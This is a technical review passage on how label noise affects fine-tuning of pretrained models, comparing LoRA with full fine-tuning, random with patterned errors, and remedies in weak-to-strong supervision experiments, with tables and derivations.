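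For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier finding that methods which train few parameters are generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. The finding comes from Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*. They trained BERT for 20 epochs to sort film reviews into five levels of sentiment and bank customers' questions into 77 topics. Besides LoRA and prompt tuning, they tried adapters, which are small extra layers, and BitFit, which trains only the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. With 60% symmetric noise, the accuracies were:

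| Method | Share of weights trained | Sentiment, best epoch | Sentiment, last epochs | Bank questions, best epoch | Bank questions, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 47.9 | 35.5 | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| Adapters | 0.455% | 47.2 | 38.1 | 80.9 | 67.1 |
| LoRA | 0.111% | 48.2 | 46.1 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| BitFit | 0.078% | 48.1 | 43.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.024% | 47.7 | 45.7 | 83.2 | 77.2 |

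The advantage is mostly stability. On sentiment, all five methods' peak scores were within a point of each other, but full fine-tuning then lost 12 points and LoRA only 2. If full fine-tuning could be stopped at its best epoch, it would trail by almost nothing on sentiment and by 2 to 5 points on the bank questions. A lower learning rate can't explain LoRA's stability, because Kim and colleagues searched learning rates ten times as high for the small methods as for full fine-tuning.

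Limiting what fine-tuning can change also makes the correct labels harder to learn. When some labels were wrong, methods that train few parameters fitted the correct ones noticeably worse than they did on a clean dataset. With 40% asymmetric noise on the bank questions, prompt tuning peaked at 61.6% and LoRA at 64.5%, while full fine-tuning reached 66.9%.

Kim and colleagues therefore tried to reserve the adapters' limited capacity for correct labels. Their method, CleaR, uses the adapters more often on training examples with a low loss, because these are more likely to have correct labels, and often skips the adapters on other examples. It also keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones. On sentiment classification with 60% label noise, CleaR raised the adapters' accuracy in the last epochs from 38.1% to 49.7%. Without keeping predictions close to earlier ones, it still reached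 48.6%. Skipping adapters at random gave only 40.5%, so choosing the right examples evidently helped much more than using the adapters less.

### The capacity argument for LoRA

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, tries to calculate how much noise LoRA can fit. For a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$
W = W_0 + BA
$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. The number $r$ is the rank of the change, and it is usually much smaller than $d$ or $k$.

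Together, $B$ and $A$ contain $r(d+k)$ numbers, but some of this freedom is redundant. Doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$, for example, leaves $BA$ the same. More generally, any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$ gives the same product through $BM$ and $M^{-1}A$. Subtracting these $r^2$ redundant choices leaves

$$
r(d+k) - r^2 = r(d+k-r)
$$

numbers that can vary independently. Each training example places at least one condition on the change. If there are more than $r(d+k-r)$ examples, the conditions outnumber the adjustable numbers, so there are some labellings that no rank-$r$ change can fit.

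The attention matrices in BERT are 768 by 768. A rank-8 change to one of them has $8 \times (768+768-8) = 12{,}224$ adjustable numbers, about 2% of the matrix's 589,824 entries. This change alone could not fit every possible labelling of 20,000 training examples.

The bound guarantees that some labellings can't be fitted, but the labels in a particular noisy dataset may not be among them. The bound is also looser for classification, which needs only the right class to score highest rather than an exact output, and Steele recommends reading it qualitatively in that case. LoRA also usually changes many matrices at once. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, it made rank-4 changes to two matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers. These changes have roughly 147,000 adjustable numbers in total, while the sentiment dataset has only 8,544 training sentences. A shortage of parameters therefore probably can't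 explain LoRA's stability there. LoRA may instead fit the noise too slowly to finish in 20 epochs.

Steele also derives the best rank, which has to be high enough to learn the task but low enough to avoid fitting noise. With $n$ examples and noise rate $\eta$, the expected error is, up to constant factors,

$$
r^{-2\alpha} + \frac{rd}{n} + \frac{\eta\, rd}{n}
$$

The first term is the part of the task that a rank-$r$ change misses, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly it shrinks as the rank rises. The second is the error from having limited data, and the third is the extra error from wrong labels. The sum is smallest when the rank is proportional to

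$$
\left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)}
$$

More noise lowers the best rank only slightly. With $\alpha = 1$, going from clean labels to 30% noise lowers it by 8%, for example from 8 to 7.3. This change is too small to notice in practice, because people usually try ranks of 4, 8 and 16.

Steele tested ranks from 2 to 64 with DistilBERT on AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics. At 30% symmetric noise, a rank of about 8 worked best. Steele doesn't report the best rank for clean labels, so the test can't show whether noise lowers the best rank.

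Training accuracy supports the capacity argument better. After 50 epochs on clean labels, LoRA adapters of every rank fitted more than 99% of the training set. On noisy labels, adapters of ranks 2 and 4 stayed below 100%, while those of ranks 32 and 64 came close to 100% even with 40% noise. So a low rank limited memorisation, but high-rank adapters could still memorise most of the wrong labels.

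Comparing adapters of different ranks also helps to find wrong labels. Steele trained LoRA adapters of rank 4 and rank 16, and flagged the examples that the rank-16 adapter fitted much better. At 30% noise, the F1 score for detecting wrong labels was 91.1% on AG News but only 64.9% on CIFAR-10. Finding the errors didn't make the model more accurate on AG News, where the method's classification accuracy was 91.5%, the same as for ordinary training. All of these tests used symmetric noise, and Steele didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

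### A direct comparison on GPT-2

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* includes such a comparison as a check within a broader study. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 2 to judge the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples by replacing the label, answer or translation with a wrong one, by putting typing errors into about 10% of the input's words, or by putting grammatical errors into about 15% of them.

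Errors in the input did little harm. On sentiment, they changed accuracy by less than half a point even when 40% of the examples had them. The scores for the other two tasks at the same 40% rate were as follows (F1 for questions and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, for translation):

| Task and model | Clean | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
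| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers also changed the models' features most, mainly in the later layers, which contained most of the information about the task. The researchers measured this with a similarity score that is 1 when a layer arranges the same inputs in the same way in two models. The score was at least 0.89 between models trained on clean labels with different random seeds, but only 0.11 to 0.42 between a model trained on clean data and one trained on noisy data. The early layers and the models' attention patterns changed little.

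The researchers fully fine-tuned only GPT-2 in these experiments, so they also trained it with LoRA on the sentiment task to check whether the fine-tuning method mattered. With 40% of the labels flipped, LoRA scored 73.9% and full fine-tuning 75.5%, so LoRA gave no advantage.

A difference of less than 2 points means little here, because results at this noise rate varied widely between runs. Llama 2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% with three random seeds. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, LoRA led by more than 10 points on sentiment in the last epochs, and it had no comparable lead with GPT-2. Training length may explain this, since GPT-2 trained for 3 epochs and BERT for 20, and BERT's results with the two methods differed little at their best epochs. The label errors also differed. The 75.5% comes from flipping labels on examples that the researchers had selected for their influence,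 while flipping 40% of labels at random left GPT-2 at 82.3%.

### What full fine-tuning does to the features

The distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in full fine-tuning happens even when every label is correct. To explain it, they analyse a model with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the new last layer. With squared error and step size $h$, one training example $(x, y)$ changes $B$ by

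$$
\Delta B = 2h\,(y - v^\top Bx)\,v\,x^\top
$$

If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$, so training never changes its features $Bu$. Training does change the features of familiar inputs, and $v$ adapts to those changes, so it works badly on very different inputs, whose features have stayed the same.

Across ten image datasets with correct labels, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on test images like the training images, and a linear probe averaged 83%. On test images from a different source, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and the probe 66%. To fix this, Kumar and colleagues train a probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. Since $v$ already fits the data, $y - v^\top Bx$ is small and the features change much less. This raised accuracy over ordinary full fine-tuning by 10 points on images from a different source and by 1 point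 on images like the training images.

Wrong labels undermine this remedy. Suppose the label is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the probe has learned to predict every animal correctly. The difference $y - v^\top Bx$ is then 0 for each correctly labelled dog but −2 for each dog labelled "cat", so only the wrong labels change the features when full fine-tuning begins. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues compared probing followed by full fine-tuning with a probe alone on CIFAR-10. With clean labels, accuracy was 95.9% with fine-tuning and 90.2% with the probe alone. With the human labels, 40% of which are wrong, accuracy was 71.9% with fine-tuning and 85.3% with the probe alone.

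Full fine-tuning can still be better at moderate noise rates, because it adapts the features to the task. Ahn and colleagues compared it with probing for six pretrained networks on CIFAR-100. At 60% symmetric noise, full fine-tuning reached a higher best accuracy for five of the six, by at least 6 points. At 90%, the probe was better for five of the six, sometimes by a lot. With CLIP's image network, for example, the probe reached 51.2% and full fine-tuning 27.5%.

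Ahn and colleagues' method trains a probe, uses the probe's losses to discard examples that are probably mislabelled, and then fine-tunes the whole network on the rest. With the vision transformer, it reached 90.5% at 60% noise and 84.5% at 90%, compared with 88.6% and 63.4% for plain full fine-tuning. Changing all the weights seems to do little harm once most of the wrong labels have been removed.

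### Why these limits may not help with weak labels

Burns and colleagues tried several of these limits on strong students with weak supervisors. They used LoRA at a range of ranks, trained a probe before full fine-tuning, and increased weight decay and dropout. None significantly improved on plain fine-tuning. The tests were preliminary, and the team didn't fully tune each method, so better settings might have helped.

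There may also have been little memorisation for the limits to prevent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, LoRA's advantage on sentiment appeared only when training continued past the best epoch, but the reward models in the weak-to-strong experiments were trained for only one epoch. Burns and colleagues add that their students were already bad at imitating weak labels, and that regularisation might matter more for students that can fit those labels well.

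A more basic problem is that fitting a weak supervisor's mistakes may take very little capacity. Suppose a supervisor labels every review that mentions a refund as negative, including "They gave me a refund at once, wonderful service". A rank-1 LoRA change has the form $BA = ba^\top$, with one column $b$ and one row $a^\top$. It adds

$$
(a^\top h)\,b
$$

to a layer's output, where $h$ is the layer's input. If $a^\top h$ is 1 for reviews that mention a refund and 0 for all others, and $b$ pushes the model towards "negative", this one change can reproduce the mistake in every such review. In a 768 by 768 matrix, it has 1,535 adjustable numbers, and it works equally well for ten reviews or ten million. Random errors in the same reviews would have no such feature in common, so the model would need further adjustments to fit them one by one.

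Steele's bound gives no protection here, because a low-rank change can fit the supervisor's labelling. Lowering the rank further could make things worse if the supervisor's mistaken rule is simpler than the right one.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove a more general limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs for which the most likely label is wrong. With $K$ classes, any method that learns only from the noisy labels must, in the worst case, have an error rate at least

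$$
\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\varepsilon
$$

above the best possible one, however many examples it has. For the human labels on CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ was at most about 4%, but for a weak supervisor it is the whole error rate. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on a two-class task, the limit is 20 percentage points. A student can do better on a particular task, but only if something other than the labels, such as its pretrained features, favours the right answer.

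Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that limiting what fine-tuning can change helps less when label errors depend on the input. In sentiment classification with 60% of the labels wrong, LoRA led full fine-tuning in the last epochs by 10.6 points with symmetric noise but only 0.9 points with feature-dependent noise.

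## What happens when the wrong labels follow a pattern

Random errors do little harm to a pretrained model because they have nothing in common, so the model has to fit each one separately. If the errors share a feature that the model can detect, the model can learn them all together, perhaps as quickly as it learns the task.

### Keyword rules compared with random flips

Zhu and colleagues tested BERT on both kinds of error. For random noise, they changed some of the labels in AG News, which gave them 108,000 English training texts in four topics. For patterned noise, they used the Hausa and Yorùbá news headlines whose labels came from word lists. They chose when to stop training by accuracy on equally noisy validation labels, and measured the final accuracy on correct ones:

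| Dataset and kind of error | Wrong labels | Trained on correct labels | Trained on noisy labels, stopped early | Trained on noisy labels to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, symmetric | 40% | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG News, symmetric | 70% | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| AG News, pair noise | 45% | 94.4 | 88.9 | 64.7 |
| Yorùbá, word lists | 33% | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Hausa, word lists | 50% | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

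With 70% of the labels wrong at random, BERT lost 9 points. On Hausa, with 50% wrong, it lost 37. (The paper's text gives these losses as about 10% and up to 35%.)

Early stopping raised accuracy by 42 points on AG News at 70% noise, but by less than a point on Yorùbá and not at all on Hausa. Using correct validation labels to decide when to stop changed accuracy on Yorùbá and Hausa by only 1 to 2 points on average. BERT seems never to have reached a stage where it had learned the topics but not the word lists' mistakes.

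Zhu and colleagues also measured how well the losses on individual training examples separated wrong labels from correct ones when training stopped. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. On AG News, the figure was above 90% with 70% symmetric noise but much lower with the word-list labels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that BERT fits correct and wrong labels at similar rates when the errors come from rules. For example, a sports headline that mentions Nairobi and is labeled "Africa" would get a low loss early on, because "Nairobi" also predicts that label in all the other headlines that mention it.

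When the wrong labels follow a pattern, methods that look for high-loss examples find few of them. Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other to train on, reduced accuracy on Hausa from 47.0% to 31.7%.

The AG News and Hausa experiments differ in more than the kind of noise. The Hausa experiment used a different language, a multilingual version of BERT, texts about a quarter as long, and only 2,045 training examples. These differences alone can't explain why accuracy on Hausa fell from 83.6% to 47.0%, since both figures come from the same model and the same headlines. But a small dataset may make any noise more harmful, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test random errors on the Hausa headlines, so we don't know how much of the drop is due to the pattern.

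The Hausa labels also break the usual assumption that the correct label is the most common one for each class. Wrong labels outnumber correct ones for "nigeria", and many headlines about politics are labeled "nigeria". Even random errors at those rates could mislead a model.

Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The Yorùbá labels do satisfy the assumption, and only a third of them are wrong, yet BERT lost 10 points, compared with 2 on AG News at 40% symmetric noise. Zhu and colleagues also gave the model the true transition matrix, so that it could account for how often each class gets each wrong label. This raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9% on AG News with 45% pair noise, but it made no difference on Hausa (46.6%) and added only about a point on Yorùbá. The matrix shows how often politics headlines are labeled "nigeria", but not which ones.

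### Wrong pictures from a web search

The image experiments of Jiang and colleagues seem to point the other way. Besides flipping labels at random, they made versions of Stanford Cars and Mini-ImageNet with errors from the web. They ran image searches for each class and had three to five people check whether each result matched its label. They then replaced up to 80% of the original training pictures with results that didn't match, and kept the labels as they were. Among the wrong pictures for "ladybug", for example, were flies and other insects. At 40% noise, standard training gave these accuracies:

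| Dataset and starting point | Symmetric, best epoch | Symmetric, end | Web, best epoch | Web, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3 | 56.8 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4 | 37.2 | 77.4 | 76.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6 | 61.0 | 80.7 | 74.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9 | 43.5 | 64.5 | 54.7 |

In most of these comparisons, web errors did less harm than random (symmetric) ones. The exception is the pretrained network's best epoch on Mini-ImageNet, where the two did about equal harm. Even at 80% noise, its best accuracy was 76.3% with web errors and 76.1% with random ones. By the end of training, though, accuracy had fallen to 64.6% with web errors and 19.7% with random ones.

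Pretraining also helped less with web errors. On Stanford Cars at 40% noise, the pretrained network led the one trained from scratch by 5 points at its best epoch, compared with 29 points for symmetric noise. Its lead still grew with the noise rate, from almost nothing with clean labels to 17 points at 80%, so pretraining gives some protection against this kind of error. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained architectures on web noise, those that were more accurate on ImageNet usually did better, with correlations of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. They found no such correlation when they trained the same architectures from scratch.

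Patterned errors are so harmful in Hausa and so mild here most likely because the Hausa test set contains the kinds of examples the model has learned to mislabel. A model that learns to file politics headlines under "nigeria" will fail on the politics headlines in the test set. Many of the web pictures, however, show things outside all of the classes, and a network that learns to call flies ladybugs makes no mistakes on a test set that contains no flies. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that the web pictures do less harm because they resemble the class whose label they carry. A fly looks more like a ladybug than a random picture does, so it may even teach the network something useful. Their experiments don't separate these two explanations, but they do rule out a third, that the network benefits because the wrong pictures come from a different source than the rest. Datasets made entirely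 of web pictures gave similar results.

The text and image results agree on early stopping. On Stanford Cars with web errors, the pretrained network's test accuracy fell only 0.8 points between its best epoch and its last, far less than with symmetric noise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn the correct labels first when the errors come from the web. The small drop is weak evidence for this, because a network that learned the correct labels first and then memorised harmless errors would also show a small drop. The losses that Zhu and colleagues recorded are more direct evidence.

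Both studies also found that methods for handling noise helped less with realistic errors. Jiang and colleagues' MentorMix trains a network on blends of pictures, favouring pictures whose labels are probably correct. On Mini-ImageNet at 50% noise, it raised the best accuracy of a network trained from scratch by 16.3 points with symmetric noise and by 2.4 points with web noise.

A weak supervisor's errors are more like those in the Hausa labels, because the supervisor mislabels the same kinds of input that the student will later have to label. A student that learns those errors will repeat them.

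### Labels with the same accuracy and different errors

Burns and colleagues directly tested how much the kind of label error affects a student. They used the features that a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family produced for SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe on only the first few features, and the student was a probe on all of them, trained on the supervisor's labels for 13,000 questions. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight.

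The student did little better than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct. The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until their error rate matched the supervisor's. The student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels themselves.

Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors but kept the patterned ones, although the features and training method were the same for both kinds of error.

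These were linear probes on one dataset. With full fine-tuning on several language tasks, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels for each task, all with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak model. In the others, they started from correct labels and flipped those of:

- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
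- the examples that the same strong model got right most confidently

The PGR varied widely between these sets, and so did the course of training. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. With errors on the longest prompts, they began to learn them much sooner. Any language model can easily detect the length of a prompt, so "give the wrong answer if the prompt is long" is a simple rule to learn, even though it has nothing to do with the task.

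In the most extreme test, the researchers ended each prompt with the supervisor's weak label, written as a sentence saying that the answer was correct or incorrect and asking what the student thought. The student could then match every label by reading that sentence. Its average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Its pretraining was the same as before, but it could fit the labels without using anything it knew about the tasks.

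### How many mistakes students copy

On a two-class task, a little arithmetic shows what agreement between student and supervisor means. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on a share $a$ of the examples that the supervisor gets right, and on a share $b$ of those it gets wrong. Then

$$
\text{agreement} = wa + (1-w)\,b
\qquad
\text{student accuracy} = wa + (1-w)(1-b)
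$$

because a student that rejects a wrong answer must give the right one when there are only two. With $w = 0.7$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.7$, the student agrees with its supervisor 87.5% of the time and is right 75.5% of the time. It beats its supervisor by more than 5 points while copying 70% of its mistakes.

After plain fine-tuning, the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments were usually in this position. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have been copying some of the mistakes. By the formula, agreement is lower than the student's accuracy only if $b$ is below one half, meaning the student rejects most of the mistakes. Students did this in only a handful of settings, and only with the confidence term.

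Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels, and the researchers didn't stop training early in this comparison. They suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. A small model may confuse two sentences because its features don't distinguish them. A large model whose features do distinguish them may have no simple rule that reproduces the confusion.

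A student that copies its supervisor less doesn't always give better answers. On chess puzzles, agreement with the supervisor also fell as students got larger, but so did the PGR. A student that rejects a wrong move can still choose another wrong one, and it may also reject good moves.

Burns and colleagues warn that the trend may not continue with human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, especially if they train on human text, so they could copy human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes.

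### Remedies for random noise on weak labels

The team tried a training loss that was designed for noisy labels, called generalised cross-entropy. If the model gives an example's label the probability $p$, the loss is

$$
\frac{1-p^q}{q}
$$

for some $q$ between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example whose label has a probability of 0.1 keeps only 20% of its usual pull on the weights, while one at 0.9 keeps 93%. The loss therefore plays down labels that the model finds implausible, which are often the wrong ones if the errors are random.

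On weak labels, this loss was no better than ordinary cross-entropy. This may be because a student that has learned to predict its supervisor's mistakes no longer assigns them low probability, so they influence its training almost as much as correct labels do.

Adding random errors to the weak labels didn't help either. It made the supervisor harder to imitate, especially early in training, but the students ended up no more accurate. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues may explain this. It shows that evenly spread label flips don't move the best decision boundary, so the supervisor's boundary would still fit the labels best.

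Another experiment used only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, but not when it was right 70% to 80% of the time.

The confidence term worked much better on the language benchmarks. It replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

$$
\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\,\hat{f}
$$

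Here $s$ is the probability the supervisor assigns to "yes", and $\hat{f}$ is the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The researchers set the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch rounds to 1, since the two classes were about equally common. This keeps the student from learning to give the same answer every time.

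Suppose the right answer is "yes", the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.2, and the student gives it 0.9. In plain fine-tuning the target is 0.2, which pulls the student towards the wrong answer. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.80$, so the student still predicts "yes". But if the student has already learned the supervisor's mistake, $\hat{f}$ is 0 and the target is 0.05, which is further from the truth than the supervisor's own label. The method therefore relies on the student correctly answering, early in training, most of the examples the supervisor gets wrong.

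On the language benchmarks, that seems to have been the case for large students, whose PGR rose sharply with this method. They agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. With smaller students, the confidence term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also failed in most cases when the prompt included the supervisor's verdict. The average PGR was then 0.046, compared with about 0.8 without the verdict, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

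### When a student can correct a patterned error

A student can sometimes correct errors that follow a strict rule. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) derived conditions for this in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their example, a rule labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible".

Imagine 100 negative reviews that each contain one of these words. Ninety contain "horrible" and get the correct label. The other ten describe the film as something like "an incredible burden", so the rule labels them positive. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" hardly changes the meaning, so these ten reviews may have close neighbours among the correctly labelled ones. Suppose they have 30 such neighbours in total, and the student always gives neighbours the same label. To match the ten wrong labels, it would have to label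 the 30 neighbours positive too, contradicting 30 correct labels. If it labels all 100 reviews negative, it contradicts only the ten wrong labels. Training the student to match as many labels as possible then leads it to label every review correctly.

If the ten mislabelled reviews had only four correctly labelled neighbours, copying the mistake would contradict four labels and correcting it would contradict ten, so training would favour the mistake. The earlier example of huskies labelled "wolf" is worse, because a husky's closest neighbours are other huskies, and all of them have the wrong label.

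The theorem expresses the supply of neighbours as a number $c$. Within one class, take any large enough share $u$ of the correctly labelled examples that the student could get right. Their neighbours must include at least a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled examples. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of wrong labels in the class, which must be below one half, and let $d$ be the share of labels that the student contradicts. If the student gives all neighbours the same label and $d$ isn't too large, its error rate is at most

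$$
d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)
$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $d = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$, the student's error is at most 16%, so it must be more accurate than its labels. With $c = 0.5$, the limit is 25%, which doesn't guarantee an improvement. The full formula has another term for inputs that the student answers differently from their neighbours, and a second version of the theorem requires only that the student give most neighbours the same answer.

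Lang and colleagues tried the "incredible" and "horrible" rule on reviews from IMDb, a film website. The rule covers only 6% of the reviews, and the students trained on nothing else. One student was a linear classifier that used only the words in a review. The other was a linear probe on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. Their accuracies on test reviews were:

| | Negative reviews that the rule covers | Positive reviews that the rule covers | All reviews |
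|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | – |
| Student using words | 89.5 | 67.1 | 50.1 |
| Student using pretrained features | 95.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 |

The student using words copied the rule exactly and was useless on reviews that contained neither word. It reached 84.9% when trained on correct labels, so it wasn't too simple for the task. But "incredible" and "horrible" are separate features in this classifier, so it could fit the rule with two weights, without learning to treat paraphrases alike.

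The student with pretrained features corrected more than half of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews. On positive reviews, its 2-point gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 4.6 points. The neighbours may explain the difference. Lang and colleagues generated paraphrases with language models, including GPT-4, and estimated $c$ at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. From these values, they calculated that the student's error would be at most 5% on negative reviews, where 11% of the labels were wrong, and at most 37% on positive reviews, where 33% were wrong. The theory therefore predicted a correction only for negative reviews, which is where one occurred.

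This was one small test, however. The search for the lowest $c$ is rough and could miss worse cases, and the calculated limits leave out the term for neighbours that get different answers.

Burns and colleagues tried something similar on weak labels. They had the student rephrase each input and trained it to give the same answer to both versions, but this brought no improvement on the few datasets they tested. A weak model's mistakes may be harder to correct this way than a keyword rule's. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" changes the rule's label, but a small model that misunderstands a question may well misunderstand its paraphrase too, so inputs similar to the ones it mislabels would also be mislabelled.

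### Easy and hard patterns in the same example

When a weak model supplies the labels, a stronger student may be able to correct some of its mistakes by learning from similar examples that the weak model labels correctly for a simpler reason. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes between easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. In product reviews, "waste of money" could be an easy pattern and sarcasm a hard one. A weak model that can't recognise sarcasm will still label a sarcastic review correctly if it contains the words "waste of money". The student can learn from such reviews that sarcasm goes with a negative label, and apply this to sarcastic reviews that the weak model gets wrong.

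The student can learn this only from the examples with both patterns, so their number limits what it can learn, however large the dataset is. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both patterns the overlap density. They adapt Lang and colleagues' theorem to this case by treating these overlapping examples as the correctly labelled neighbours of examples that contain only the hard pattern.

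They tested the idea with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and linear probes on Llama 3 8B as the students, using 19 datasets. Real data don't come with their patterns marked, so the researchers had to guess which examples overlap:

1. They assumed that the examples on which the supervisor was least confident contained only hard patterns.
2. Among the rest, they counted an example as overlapping if its features were similar to those of the hard examples.

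They then built training sets with different shares of overlapping examples. In general, students did better as the share rose. When there were too few overlapping examples, or the method identified them badly, students could do worse than their supervisor. With moderate overlap they about equalled it, and with high overlap they came close to the accuracy they would have reached with correct labels. These three outcomes appeared in different datasets, so not every task has a high overlap density.

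A weakness of the experiment is that students may have improved partly because their labels were more accurate. Examples that the supervisor labels with low confidence probably have more wrong labels, and raising the share of overlapping examples removes some of these examples.

Shin and colleagues avoided the problem of guessing by running a simulation in which they controlled both patterns. The supervisor had no access to the hard pattern. As the researchers added overlapping examples, the student improved most on test examples that contained only the hard pattern, where the supervisor's labels were guesses. On examples with only the easy pattern, the student was at first less accurate than its supervisor, because of the wrong labels in its training data, but then roughly caught up.

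In this account, the student has to learn the hard pattern from the overlapping examples, but pretraining may supply it instead. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analysed a simple nonlinear model in which the student learns the easy, task-specific features from its teacher and already has the hard features, which the teacher can't learn, from pretraining.

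### Choosing a supervisor by its errors

If students copy some errors and correct others, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the student would answer 60 correctly before any training on the task. If those 60 include only 2 of the 30 questions the supervisor gets wrong, even a perfect combination of the two models would answer only 72 correctly. If they include 20 of the 30, the combination could answer at most 90 correctly.

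*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests whether the similarity between a weak supervisor and its student predicts how much the student gains from training on the supervisor's labels. It pairs four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, and measures each pair's similarity before that training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites this work as evidence that the gain depends on how well supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on their accuracy.

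*Accuracy Is Not Value* also develops a theory for students that can reproduce only part of their supervisor's output. For example, a probe restricted to the prominent directions of its features inherits the supervisor's errors along those directions and filters out the rest. If one supervisor has a squared error of 0.2, all of it along directions the student uses, the student inherits all 0.2. If another has a squared error of 0.4, but only 0.05 of it is along those directions, the student inherits only 0.05, so the less accurate supervisor is the better teacher.

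The same filtering changes the best way to combine several supervisors. Weighting them by their own errors, without considering which of those errors the student inherits, can give a result worse than the best possible one by an arbitrarily large factor. Choosing better weights requires some correct labels to identify the errors the student inherits.

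## Whether the pretrained features must already contain the right concept

Pretrained features can help a student correct its supervisor, but presumably only if they suit the task. Research on noisy labels rarely discusses how salient a concept is in a network's features, but some of it addresses a similar question by comparing tasks that suit the features with tasks that don't.

### Photographs, tissue slides and skin

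ImageNet pretraining made networks more robust on ordinary photographs but not on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of lymph-node tissue images with two classes. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, the researchers used other networks to produce the wrong labels for this comparison. They trained a pool of networks on about half of each dataset with correct labels, then labeled each remaining picture using a network picked at random from the pool. This gave noise rates of 11%, 19% and 33% on CIFAR-10.

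The researchers suggest that ImageNet pretraining may not help with tissue slides because the slides look so unlike ImageNet's photographs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They didn't measure how well frozen ImageNet features separate the two kinds of tissue or try pretraining on other slides. The paper also doesn't list accuracies for the PatchCamelyon comparison. Pretraining can help without including the same classes, since removing the related classes from ImageNet did no harm on CIFAR-10.

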